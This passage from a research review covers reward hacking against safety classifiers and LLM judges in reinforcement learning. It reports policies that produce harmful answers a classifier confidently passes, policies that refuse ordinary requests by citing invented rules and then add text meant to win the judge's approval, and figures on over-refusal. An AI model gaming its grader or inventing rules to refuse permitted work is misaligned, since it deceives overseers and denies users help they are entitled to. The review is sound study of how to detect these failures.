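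Liu and colleagues offer three arguments that Self-RedTeam's gains are real. First, when tested with WildGuard, a model trained against Qwen3Guard did slightly better than the model trained against WildGuard itself. This is good evidence against exploitation of WildGuard's individual errors, but not against exploitation of errors that both classifiers share. Second, the models also resisted new attacks, as judged by GPT-4o and the HarmBench classifier. Third, several benchmarks have predefined labels, but those labels describe the prompts, and a classifier still has to decide whether each answer is harmful or a refusal.

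### Excessive refusal in 2026

Excessive refusal remains a problem for models that reason before answering. In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to look up safety rules only when needed. The last three columns show how often Qwen3-8B refused harmless requests in three tests.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Safe answers to harmful requests | XSTest refusals | OKTest refusals | OR-Bench-Hard refusals |
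|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.9% | 3.2% | 5.3% | 15.1% |
| Short safety reminder in the instructions | 84.2% | 4.8% | 10.3% | 40.9% |
| STAR-1, an earlier fine-tuning method | 91.2% | 14.0% | 15.7% | 54.5% |
| New method, fine-tuning only | 97.2% | 12.4% | 12.3% | 43.8% |
| New method, after reinforcement learning | 99.0% | 5.6% | 7.0% | 5.2% |

A short reminder made the model refuse two fifths of the hardest harmless requests. Reinforcement learning reversed most of the refusals that fine-tuning had introduced. The main reward in this training is 1.5 for any safe response to a harmful request, 1.5 for a safe answer to a harmless one, 0.5 for refusing a harmless request and 0 for an unsafe answer. By the same calculation as for MAGIC, refusing earns more than answering on average only when more than 40% of similar requests are harmful, so this reward encourages less caution than MAGIC's.

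The largest improvement was on OR-Bench-Hard, and the harmless training prompts came from a larger collection in the same benchmark. On XSTest and OKTest, the trained model refused slightly more than the original, as did the 4B and 14B versions. Qwen3Guard supplied the reward and counted the refusals, so some of the apparent compliance could be refusals it missed.

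## Harmful answers that a safety classifier confidently passes

Helpfulness and refusal terms can stop a policy from refusing everything, but they don't prevent harmful answers that the safety classifier labels safe. In the *Jev-as-a-Reward* experiments, Lee and colleagues counted such answers throughout training to see whether the policies learned to produce more of them.

### The confidence gate

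Jev, the classifier in these experiments, is a commercial *decision model* from TypeSafe. It takes a text and a question with fixed possible answers, and returns a probability for each answer. It is cheap and fast because it doesn't generate text. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured a cost of about US$0.04 per 1,000 judgements, compared with US$12 for GPT-6, and a typical response time of 0.15 seconds, compared with 1.89 seconds.

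TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* to the product lists "confidence-gated routing" among its usage patterns. The cheap judge decides the cases it is sure about, and a stronger judge decides the rest. If *p* is the probability that an answer is harmful, Jev's confidence in its verdict is

*c* = max(*p*, 1 − *p*).

Lee and colleagues set the threshold for *c* at 0.93, which divides answers into three groups.

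| Jev's probability of harm | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 0.07 | Passes as safe without a second check |
| 0.07 to 0.93 | Goes to the stronger judge |
| 0.93 or more | Counts as harmful without a second check |

A *confident miss* is a harmful answer that the classifier confidently passes. It is never sent to the stronger judge, so replacing that judge with a better one would not catch it. In most of the training runs, Lee and colleagues used no second judge and rewarded the policy with 1 − *p*. In those runs, a confident miss receives a reward of at least 0.93, nearly as much as a refusal.

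Using Jev's confidence to decide which comparisons to send to GPT-6 works well on ordinary comparisons. Li and colleagues had Jev choose the better answer in each of 1,610 test pairs, then sent the 31% with the lowest confidence to GPT-6. The combination was right 0.9 percentage points more often than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. Jev's confidence predicted its errors less well when the worse answer had the more elaborate style, and a policy in training might learn to exploit this.

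A classifier's confidence is only useful if it matches its accuracy. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that nine safety classifiers tended to be overconfident, and that their confidence became much less reliable on attacks. Jev's stated probabilities are more accurate than those of Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard on the same human-labelled answers. But even a perfectly calibrated classifier will confidently pass some harmful answers. If it gives 1,000 answers a 2% probability of harm and passes them all, about 20 of them will be harmful.

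### Errors before training

Before training any policy, Lee and colleagues ran Jev and two open classifiers on WildGuardTest, a set of human-labelled answers that includes 267 harmful ones. To make the comparison fair, they had each classifier abstain on the 19.4% of answers it was least confident about.

| Classifier | Confident misses, of 267 | Confident false alarms | Confident misses if 30% of answers go to the stronger judge |
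|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 29 | 4 | 20 |
| WildGuard | 33 | 1 | 26 |

Jev's confident errors all favour a policy in safety training. An attacker in red-teaming would have gained nothing from them, because it benefits from false alarms. *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 safety classifiers, also found that Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard miss harm much more often than they raise false alarms, while the ShieldGemma models and Llama Guard 2 do the reverse. But the direction depends on the sample, and on the red-team replies that Wan and colleagues labelled, Llama Guard 3 had more false alarms than misses.

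Of the 30 harmful answers that Jev missed, Llama Guard 3 confidently missed 15 and WildGuard missed 16. If the classifiers' errors were independent, each overlap would be only three or four answers. Some of the overlap may come from debatable human labels, because when annotators wrongly label an answer harmful, every classifier that correctly passes it appears to have missed it.

Crude manipulation rarely changed Jev's verdicts. Adding an opinion, an appeal to authority or a claim of safety to 801 harmful answers reversed at most 1.7% of its harmful verdicts and none of the confident ones.

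A stricter threshold of 0.99 reduced Jev's confident misses from 11.2% to 1.9% of the harmful answers, but it sent 63% of all answers to the stronger judge. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, found a similar trade-off when they used a stronger judge. GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of a small model's wrong answers to hard mathematics problems. GPT-4.1 accepted about 5%, but it rejected 46% of all answers although only 39% were wrong.

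### Share and amount

Jev cannot count its own misses, so Lee and colleagues used two held-out judges. Qwen3Guard scored every answer written during training, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored every answer to a harmful prompt. For each judge, the researchers calculated two figures:

- The *share* is the percentage of harmful answers that Jev confidently passes.
- The *amount* is the percentage of all answers to harmful prompts that are harmful and that Jev confidently passes.

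The amount equals the rate of harmful answers multiplied by the share. The two can move in opposite directions, as in this invented example with 1,000 answers to harmful prompts in each period.

| | Harmful answers | Confident misses | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 100 | 10 | 10% | 1.0% |
| Late, *concentration* | 20 | 5 | 25% | 0.5% |
| Late, *escape* | 50 | 20 | 40% | 2.0% |

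In *concentration*, training removes the harm that Jev detects faster than the harm it misses, so there are fewer confident misses, but they make up a larger share of the remaining harm. In *escape*, the policy produces more confident misses than before. In both cases, the share rises while the total number of harmful answers falls, so a developer who tracked only the share would raise an alarm both times, and one who tracked only the total would approve both.

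Lee and colleagues compared the first 50 training steps with steps 150 to 299. They counted a change as significant if its 95% interval excluded zero. They calculated the interval by resampling whole prompts, because the eight answers to each prompt tend to be alike.

An experiment by Rajput and colleagues shows why the count needs a judge outside the system. They repeatedly fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on corrections to the answers that GPT-4o mini had rejected. GPT-4o mini's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. The experiment was a single run and did not use reinforcement learning.

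### Training on the probability

Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several rewards. The table shows six Llama runs as measured by Qwen3Guard. Each pair of numbers compares the early and late periods.

| Reward | Harmful answers | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability, first run | 10.3% → 3.0% | 14.3% → 18.1% | 1.48% → 0.54% |
| Jev's probability, second run | 13.9% → 4.0% | 12.5% → 32.1% | 1.74% → 1.30% |
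| Jev's yes/no verdict, first run | 17.1% → 16.5% | 14.1% → 23.9% | 2.41% → 3.93% |
| Jev's yes/no verdict, second run | 19.5% → 12.4% | 10.3% → 30.2% | 2.00% → 3.74% |
| WildGuard's probability, first run | 8.8% → 0.4% | 3.1% → 55.2% | 0.27% → 0.21% |
| WildGuard's probability, second run | 10.1% → 0.6% | 1.5% → 33.0% | 0.16% → 0.21% |

Eleven runs on the two models used Jev's probability as the reward for harmful prompts. The amount fell in all 11 by Qwen3Guard's labels, significantly in seven, and in ten by gpt-oss's labels. The share rose in most runs, so the usual pattern was concentration.

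Confident misses can fall almost as fast as harmful answers. In the first run in the table, harmful answers fell by 71% and confident misses by 64%.

Training removed answers that the reward hardly penalised, probably because the policy learned to refuse harmful requests in general, including those for which Jev would have missed a harmful answer. Early in this run, the policy also wrote only about 1.5 confident misses per step, spread over many kinds of request, so no single kind had much *exposure* in the sense used by Lyu and colleagues.

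A probability reward does not guarantee this result. Wang also rewarded policies with a judge's probability, and the policies still learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Those policies had no equivalent of a refusal, which is easy to produce, earns a high reward, and is correct by the grader's definition.

### A yes/no reward from the same judge

In two Llama runs, Lee and colleagues set the reward to 1 if Jev's probability *p* was below 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. Passed harm rose significantly, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points, which meets the definition of escape. It also rose when measured with gpt-oss's labels.

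A standard benchmark would not have revealed the problem. On HarmBench, the attack success rate fell from 28.7% for the original model to 16.3% and 16.7%, so the models looked safer.

With the yes/no reward, 92% of the groups for harmful prompts had eight equal rewards and so taught the policy nothing, compared with 70% to 75% with the probability. If each answer independently passes with probability *q*, the chance that all eight rewards are equal is

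*q*⁸ + (1 − *q*)⁸.

At a pass rate of 95%, the share of groups that give no signal is already 66%. The problem also occurs outside safety. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) logged 800 groups of four answers to mathematics problems and found that 69% of the groups gave no signal.

Lee and colleagues add that the remaining groups give an oversized signal under the yes/no reward, where their rewards had a standard deviation of about 0.41, compared with 0.06 under the probability. But their training divided rewards by the group's standard deviation, which removes most of this difference. A better explanation may be that the threshold discards information.

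Suppose a group contains seven refusals with a *p* of 0.01 and one confident miss with a *p* of 0.05. The yes/no reward gives all eight a 1, so every advantage is zero. The probability reward gives the refusals 0.99 and the miss 0.95, and dividing by the spread turns that small gap into an advantage of about −2.5 for the miss. If an answer that Jev flags replaces one refusal, the yes/no reward gives the confident miss the same positive advantage as the remaining refusals.

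This explanation holds only if Jev rates its confident misses as slightly more harmful than refusals on average, which the experiment did not test. Other research shows that the effect of a threshold depends on the score. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models trained to draw boxes around objects in images did well at a given accuracy level when rewarded only for exceeding it, but fell behind at stricter levels. *Echo-N1* (2025) reports a benefit for empathetic conversation, where rounding a reward model's score to discrete values delayed reward hacking. A threshold may help when score differences beyond it are mostly noise and hurt when they still track quality.

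The evidence against yes/no rewards is also narrower than the two significant results suggest. Lee and colleagues did not test Jev's yes/no reward on Qwen. When they used GPT-4o mini's yes/no verdicts instead, the amount rose on Llama and fell on Qwen, but none of those changes was significant.

In a later breakdown by topic, the rise under Jev's yes/no reward was significant only for medical prompts (5.2 points) and mental-health prompts (6.7 points). gpt-oss's labels showed no significant change on those prompts. The early period contained fewer than 60 of these prompts in each run, and the researchers had not planned this comparison.

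### WildGuard as the reward

When WildGuard supplied the reward, the two held-out judges gave different results. The amount stayed near 0.2% by Qwen3Guard's labels, but the share rose steeply because the harm that WildGuard could detect had almost disappeared. The amount rose in both runs by gpt-oss's labels, significantly in one (from 0.95% to 2.01%) but not in the other (from 1.18% to 1.54%).

Most of the answers behind this increase began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such answers "unsafe". If it had been the only held-out judge, the researchers would have seen no sign of escape.

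Two benchmarks also gave conflicting results. The HarmBench attack success rate fell to 4.0% and 6.3%, but the average StrongREJECT score, which is higher for more harmful replies, rose from 0.018 for the original model to 0.046 and 0.031. No one checked the answers from these runs, so it is unclear how many were harmful.

### What people found

Two annotators labelled 200 answers from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs that used Jev's probability and a stronger KL penalty than the runs in the table.

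| Verdicts before the audit | Answers | Harmful by the final human label |
|---|---|---|
| Jev confident that the answer is safe, Qwen3Guard agrees | 98 | 0.1%, after reweighting |
| Jev confident that the answer is safe, Qwen3Guard disagrees | 60 | 13.3% |
| Jev uncertain | 40 | 22.5% |
| Jev confident that the answer is harmful | 2 | not reported |

Qwen3Guard's disagreements include answers it labeled "controversial", but the share and the amount use only its "unsafe" label. Of the 18 audited answers it labeled "unsafe", people judged two (11.1%) harmful. Qwen3Guard, the held-out judge, therefore overstated confident misses about seven- to ninefold. The decline in the amount could still be real if Qwen3Guard overstated the amount by the same factor throughout training, but the audit can't confirm this because it sampled only the end of training.

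The human labels are also uncertain. Agreement between the two annotators was low (Cohen's kappa of 0.21), and when they disagreed, the final label followed one annotator chosen for this purpose. The annotators did not agree that any of the ten confident misses in the audit was harmful. These answers seem to be borderline cases that people also find hard to judge.

Qwen3Guard had classified at least two of the ten as safe, so the measured amount of harm excludes some that people found. The audit did not cover the runs with the yes/no reward, so the evidence of escape in those runs comes entirely from automated judges.

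### Sending uncertain answers to a stronger judge

Stronger judges caught only one of the ten confident misses. GPT-4o mini, the second judge in training, caught none, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one. Either the judges make the same errors as Jev, or the single annotator who assigned each label was too strict. Ten disputed answers are too few to tell which.

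A larger comparison outside safety supports the idea that graders share errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had Jev and three inexpensive LLM judges grade essays, dialogue and other text on numbered scales. On the 84 wrong verdicts in which Jev was most confident, the LLM judges gave the same answer as Jev 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies agreed with Jev at a similar rate. Human raters had often disagreed about these items, which may explain part of the overlap.

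Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated gates that sent Jev's uncertain verdicts to one of the inexpensive judges. Even with thresholds chosen on the test data, no gate beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points. Li and colleagues found a similar result with GPT-6. Where Jev was at least 90% confident, it was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-6 94.4%, so having GPT-6 check those verdicts would not have raised overall accuracy.

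Better judges may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more alike when the models are more accurate or come from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as capability rises. Strong judges also make the opposite error. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* includes cases in which Anthropic's Opus 4.8 counted an attack as successful even though the reply had not broken the policy.

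Lee and colleagues also tested a second judge during training. Of the nine harmful answers in the audit that Jev was uncertain about, GPT-4o mini caught seven and GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight, but they also flagged 58% and 26% of the harmless ones, respectively. When GPT-4o mini's verdicts on uncertain answers became part of the reward, the Llama models showed no clear gain in safety and refused more harmless requests. Their refusal rates on OR-Bench-Hard were 49.7% and 39.3%, compared with 25.6% and 15.7% when Jev's probability was the whole reward for harmful prompts. The researchers therefore recommend using LLM judges only for monitoring.

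Another way to choose which comparisons go to the second judge is to measure how unfamiliar they are. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained a reward model to compare two answers and to estimate how far each comparison is from its training data. A comparison could count as uncertain even if the model strongly preferred one answer. An LLM judge decided the uncertain comparisons, and the results determined each answer's advantage. Sending the uncertain comparisons to the judge led to more accurate preferences and better policies than sending the same number at random.

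In principle, the method could catch a harmful answer that the classifier confidently passes if the answer looks unlike anything in the training data, but not if it resembles ordinary safe text. Lee and colleagues did not test the method because it compares pairs of answers, while Jev scores them one at a time.

### Keeping the model helpful

Using Jev's probability alone made the models safer but less helpful. Lee and colleagues therefore tried another reward for the borderline and ordinary prompts that made up 60% of training:

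*r* = *h*/4 − *p*_refusal,

where *h* is Jev's helpfulness score from 0 to 4 and *p*_refusal is its probability that the answer is a refusal. An excellent answer earns about 1 and a plain refusal about −1. The table gives results for two runs of each kind. The last column shows how often gpt-oss preferred the trained model's answers to those of the original.

| Model and reward | HarmBench attack success | Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard | Win rate against the original |
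|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 28.7% | 28.7% | 50% |
| Llama, probability only | 4.0%, 15.3% | 25.6%, 15.7% | 22.7%, 34.1% |
| Llama, with helpfulness | 1.7%, 3.3% | 42.8%, 22.9% | 59.4%, 53.2% |
| Qwen, original | 24.0% | 17.9% | 50% |
| Qwen, probability only | 5.3%, 4.7% | 47.8%, 76.9% | 16.8%, 19.7% |
| Qwen, with helpfulness | 2.7%, 11.7% | 70.2%, 26.6% | 44.1%, 46.5% |

With the helpfulness term, Llama became safer and its answers beat the original model's. They were also shorter, so the judge was not simply rewarding length. Qwen recovered most but not all of its lost helpfulness.

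The models still refused too often, and their refusal rates varied widely between runs. Two Qwen models that differed only in random seed refused 70% and 27% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard. The reward penalised refusals of borderline prompts, but a penalty of this size did not reliably prevent them.

Results also changed within runs. With yes/no verdicts from GPT-4o mini, one Llama model had a HarmBench attack success rate of 73.0% at step 100, 1.7% at step 200 and 7.7% at step 300. A developer who tests only the final model could miss these changes.

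### Testing a judge before using it as a reward

Lee and colleagues turn their method into a procedure with four stages:

1. **Choose the question and the threshold.** Before training, write a yes/no question for each label and keep it fixed. On about 100 human-labelled answers, find the lowest threshold at which the judge's confident verdicts are at least 95% accurate.
2. **Check existing answers.** Count confident misses and confident false alarms on human-labelled data. Add misleading sentences to harmful answers, and compare the judge with other classifiers that pass on the same proportion of answers.
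3. **Train a policy and measure the amount.** Have two held-out judges score the answers. The reward passes if the amount falls significantly by the main judge's labels, and it fails if the amount rises significantly. If the result is unclear, or the second judge finds a significant rise, go to the next stage.
4. **Ask people.** Label a sample of late answers, including some that the judge and the held-out judge both call safe. Test whether a stronger judge catches the misses.

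For each new version of the judge, developers repeat the second and third stages and check that the old threshold still meets the 95% rule, but if they switch to a different judge, they need to repeat all four stages. The second stage takes few resources to repeat. Jev's next version agreed with the old one on at least 98.2% of verdicts in each dataset and made 29 confident misses instead of 30.

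Reapplying the threshold rule would have lowered the threshold from 0.93 to 0.86 because of one or two of the 100 answers. The researchers kept 0.93 to avoid loosening the gate by chance. They had fixed only the threshold rule before the study and derived the other criteria from its results, so the procedure still needs testing on new judges and policies.

### How far the results extend

The experiments cover two policy models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, one training algorithm and single-turn conversations. Each main reward had two runs per model, and those two runs often differed from each other as much as the rewards did. Only two classifiers, Jev and WildGuard, supplied the probability rewards.

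Larger policies may be harder to check. When Rajput and colleagues kept the judge fixed and increased the size of the model answering mathematics problems from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 12% to 55%. The larger models made fewer obvious mistakes. If harmful answers follow the same pattern, a safety gate that works for an 8-billion-parameter policy could pass a much larger share of a stronger policy's harmful answers.

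## Making the grader harder to fool

Penalties and auxiliary terms are meant to keep the policy away from the grader's errors, but they leave those errors in place. Developers can also try to remove the errors by improving the grader. In the most useful experiments, researchers train a new policy against the improved grader, because a better score on a fixed test does not show that the fix worked. They have done this with graders of mathematics, summaries, general helpfulness and medical advice. How far the results apply to safety classifiers mostly has to be inferred.

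### Training the grader on its own mistakes

*Adversarial training* means finding inputs that a model gets wrong and adding them, correctly labelled, to its training data. For a reward model, the hard part is finding such inputs without paying people to read thousands of answers. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained an attacker to find them, a method they call Adv-RM. Two reward models score each of the attacker's answers. *R*₁ is the score from the model under attack, and *R*₂ is the score from a second model. If *R*₁ is above the average for ordinary answers to the same prompt, the attacker earns

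*R*₁ − λ*R*₂,

with λ set to 8, 10 or 12. Any other answer earns less. With λ at 10, an answer that scores 1 on the first model and −2 on the second earns 21, while an answer that scores 3 on both earns −27. The attacker therefore looks for errors that the two models don't share, and it will miss any answer that both overrate.

The researchers kept only answers on which the two models disagreed far more than usual. They paired each with an ordinary answer to the same prompt and labelled the ordinary one as better. They then added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, retrained the reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

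These labels need no human work, but they rely on the assumption that an unusual answer with a low score from the second model is a bad answer. Human checks mostly supported this, judging that the attacks succeeded between 79% and 100% of the time against three leading reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters. Each model overrated a different kind of bad answer, usually badly formed text, and attacks on one model rarely worked on another.

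When Bukharin and colleagues trained new policies, reward hacking took two to three times as long to appear with the hardened reward model as with an ordinary one. The policies' peak quality improved only slightly, and the whole procedure took three times as much computing. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the policies worse, perhaps because the pairs were too alike.

A grader can also seem more robust just because the policy learns from it more slowly. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce hacking of checklist rewards, checks for this by also tracking the reward that training optimises. In the Adv-RM experiments, quality peaked slightly higher, which suggests that slow learning is not the whole explanation.

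The automatic labels would be the weak point for a safety classifier. The equivalent step would be to label answers harmful when one classifier confidently passes them and another flags them. In the audit by Lee and colleagues, people judged only 2 of 18 such answers harmful, so most of the new labels would have been wrong. An attacker that searches for extreme disagreement might find clearer errors, but people would still need to check a sample. Adv-RM itself barely changed the reward model's accuracy on the safety part of a standard test (85.1% compared with 85.4%).

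Hardening a grader often protects it best against the kind of error used in training. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, altered texts in several ways and penalised a reward model whenever the altered text outscored the original. The first three columns of results show how often repeated edits could make a worse answer outscore a better one. The last column shows how often an irrelevant sentence raised an answer's score.

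| Reward model trained against | Spelling and word errors | Token swaps guided by the model's gradients | Natural-looking word swaps | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Spelling and word errors | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Token swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| All three, plus small disturbances to the model's internal word representations | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

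Natural-looking swaps still almost always succeeded after combined training, though they needed an average of 83 steps instead of 49. Of the four, they are probably the closest to what a fluent policy would write.

Policies still benefited from the combined training. Tamber and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against reward models with and without it, using a KL penalty each time. An LLM judge preferred the policy from the hardened reward model in about 46% of comparisons and the other policy in 39% to 43%, with the rest tied. The hardened reward models also tended to keep policies closer to the reference model. Stronger combined training made the reward model worse at predicting preferences than one without it, yet the resulting policies were about as good as those from medium-strength training, so accuracy at predicting preferences did not reflect the benefit to policies.

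The largest reported gain is in mathematics. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) searched automatically for short strings that LLM judges accept in place of a correct answer. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter judge on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers, and the rest were a mix of these strings and realistic mistakes. They then trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy ten times against each version of the judge.

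The original judge wrongly accepted an average of 655 of the 8,000 answers in a run, and five of the ten runs exceeded 200, the researchers' threshold for collapse. The hardened judge wrongly accepted an average of 42, and no run collapsed. On an easier set of problems, hardening reduced the number of collapsed runs from three to zero. Most of the wrong answers that the original judge accepted were of a kind the search had not found, and hardening nearly eliminated those too.

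The variety of the examples mattered more than their number. Li and colleagues tested another judge with an unseen set of strings, and before hardening, at least one string fooled it on 30% of problems. Training on ten strings chosen to cover nine types lowered the figure to 4%, but training on the ten strings that had worked most often raised it to 98%.

A new search against the hardened 30-billion-parameter judge found no string that fooled it. But the policy in the main experiment was very small, and the researchers did not test judges of harmful content or repeated rounds of hardening. Math problems also have reference answers, which make new exploits easy to label correctly.

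### Taking the most cautious score

Several graders can score the same answer, in the hope that the others will not share one grader's error. The combined score may be the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. The table applies these rules to invented scores from three graders, using the variance as the penalty.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus variance |
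|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Bad, fools two graders | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Bad, fools all three | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Both cautious rules reject the answer that fools two graders, but no rule rejects the one that fools all three.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the three rules using five copies of a small reward model that differed only in their random seeds. A much larger reward model stood in for human judgement. To imitate disagreement among annotators, they reversed a quarter of the training labels in some experiments. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, neither cautious rule led to a fall in true reward, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

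Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the fall but did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. Cautious scoring is therefore useful partly because it lets the policy move further from the reference model.

Graders that share their pretraining also share many errors. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and made five reward models from each. On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate. They disagreed much more about text from trained policies, especially if their pretraining differed. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining worked best, but ensembles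 with shared pretraining still beat a single reward model.

Some exploits survived even in the best ensembles. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic layouts. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that taking the lowest score worked less well than the other rules for combining scores, whereas Coste and colleagues found it effective.

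*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that averaging suppresses errors that differ between judges, but an error they all share shifts the mean without causing disagreement, so a penalty for disagreement cannot detect it. Adding more judges may add little independent evidence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that retraining a 7-billion-parameter judge with a new seed raised the ensemble's effective size by only 0.11, far less than an independent judge would. Using models from different families did not reliably make errors more diverse either.

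Zhou measured how often three judges accepted the same wrong computer programs. Individually, the judges accepted 44.5%, 60.0% and 25.7% of the wrong programs. If their errors were independent, all three would have accepted about 7% of them, but the actual figure was 16.4%. Safety classifiers also miss some of the same cases. Taking the more cautious verdict of Jev and Llama Guard 3 would still have left 15 of Jev's 30 confident misses undetected.

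Using the most cautious verdict also adds false alarms. If three safety classifiers each wrongly flag 4% of harmless answers, and their errors are independent, 11.5% of harmless answers will be flagged by at least one. In safety training, this would push the policy towards refusal. Combining judges also doesn't remove doubts they share about good answers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that such doubts lead the trained model to refuse, even when a jury of judges supplies the reward.

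### A pessimistic reward model

A single reward model can also learn to be cautious. The conservative reward model *r* that Xu and colleagues trained on summaries learns to minimise

(average score of the answers *r* picks − average score of reference answers) + β × prediction error on human preferences.

Both averages use *r*'s own scores, and the picked answers are the best of 64. A larger β keeps *r* closer to the preference data.

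Choosing the best of *n* answers with this reward model is provably nearly as good as choosing with any other reward model, as long as the preference data cover the other model's choices well. The proof assumes that the reward model could in principle represent the true reward exactly. It gives little assurance about rare harmful answers, which the data may not cover. An exploit that the policy writes once in a million answers will also almost never appear among 64 samples, so fine-tuning has little chance to lower the exploit's score directly.

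In practice, the method helped even when training moved far from the sampled answers. In a second task, the policy continued film reviews in a positive tone, and the same grader labelled the training data and scored the final results. The policy scored 98.3% with the pessimistic reward model and no KL penalty, compared with 91.8% for ordinary training with the penalty. All the models had only about a billion parameters, and a positive tone is a much simpler quality than safety.

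### Judges that reason before scoring

Another option is to use a more capable judge. In Wang's experiments, larger judges reduced exploitation but did not stop it. One of Zhou's models learned errors by training on its own verdicts, and a 14-billion-parameter judge accepted 77% of those errors.

A judge may do better if it writes out its reasoning before giving a score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as a *gold judge*, whose scores stood in for the true quality of an answer. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its 0-to-9 scores on general requests. Some of these judges gave a score directly, while others first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. They then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges.

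| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge on fixed answers | What the gold judge's scores did during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning imitated from the gold judge | 85.9 | rose to high levels |
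| 8B, reasoning imitated from the gold judge | 89.3 | rose to high levels |

Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100. It did not predict reward hacking, since the judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking and the 4B reasoning judge, which had nearly the lowest, did not appear to. Larger judges without reasoning delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it, and a KL penalty did not prevent it either.

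The high scores came from another form of exploitation. The researchers read more than 100 answers from a Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge. The policy refused ordinary requests, such as one for an essay on good habits, by citing a rule it had made up. It then added text, meant for the judge, that approved the refusal. The gold judge's instructions already warned against such answers, and stronger warnings did not help.

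The trick also worked on a public benchmark, the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The other two policies did not do as well. A Llama policy trained with a judge that compares pairs of answers learned different tricks and scored 90.8%.

The exploit may have transferred because the reasoning judges had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, so a flaw in them was probably also in the gold judge. GPT-4.1 had no part in the training, but OpenAI made both it and the gold judge, so the two may share flaws.

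These judges rated general quality. A safety classifier would have passed the refusals, but a separate count of refusals on harmless requests would probably have exposed them.

### Rubrics and a panel of held-out judges

A single held-out judge can make the same mistakes as the training judge, so Mahmoud and colleagues used three, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, none of which contributed to the reward. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, with a rubric for each question. A weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the reward in some runs, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, supplied it in others.

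Their design separates two reasons a rubric score can rise without a real improvement. The verifier may credit a criterion the answer does not meet, or the rubric may omit something that matters. To measure *verifier failure*, they examined the criteria the verifier had newly credited every 25 steps and calculated the weighted share that all three panel judges rejected. This estimate is conservative because it requires the judges to be unanimous.

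With the weak verifier, the share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern on medical questions. With the strong verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 28% in both subjects, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the score under the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the score under the strong verifier was still rising at the end.

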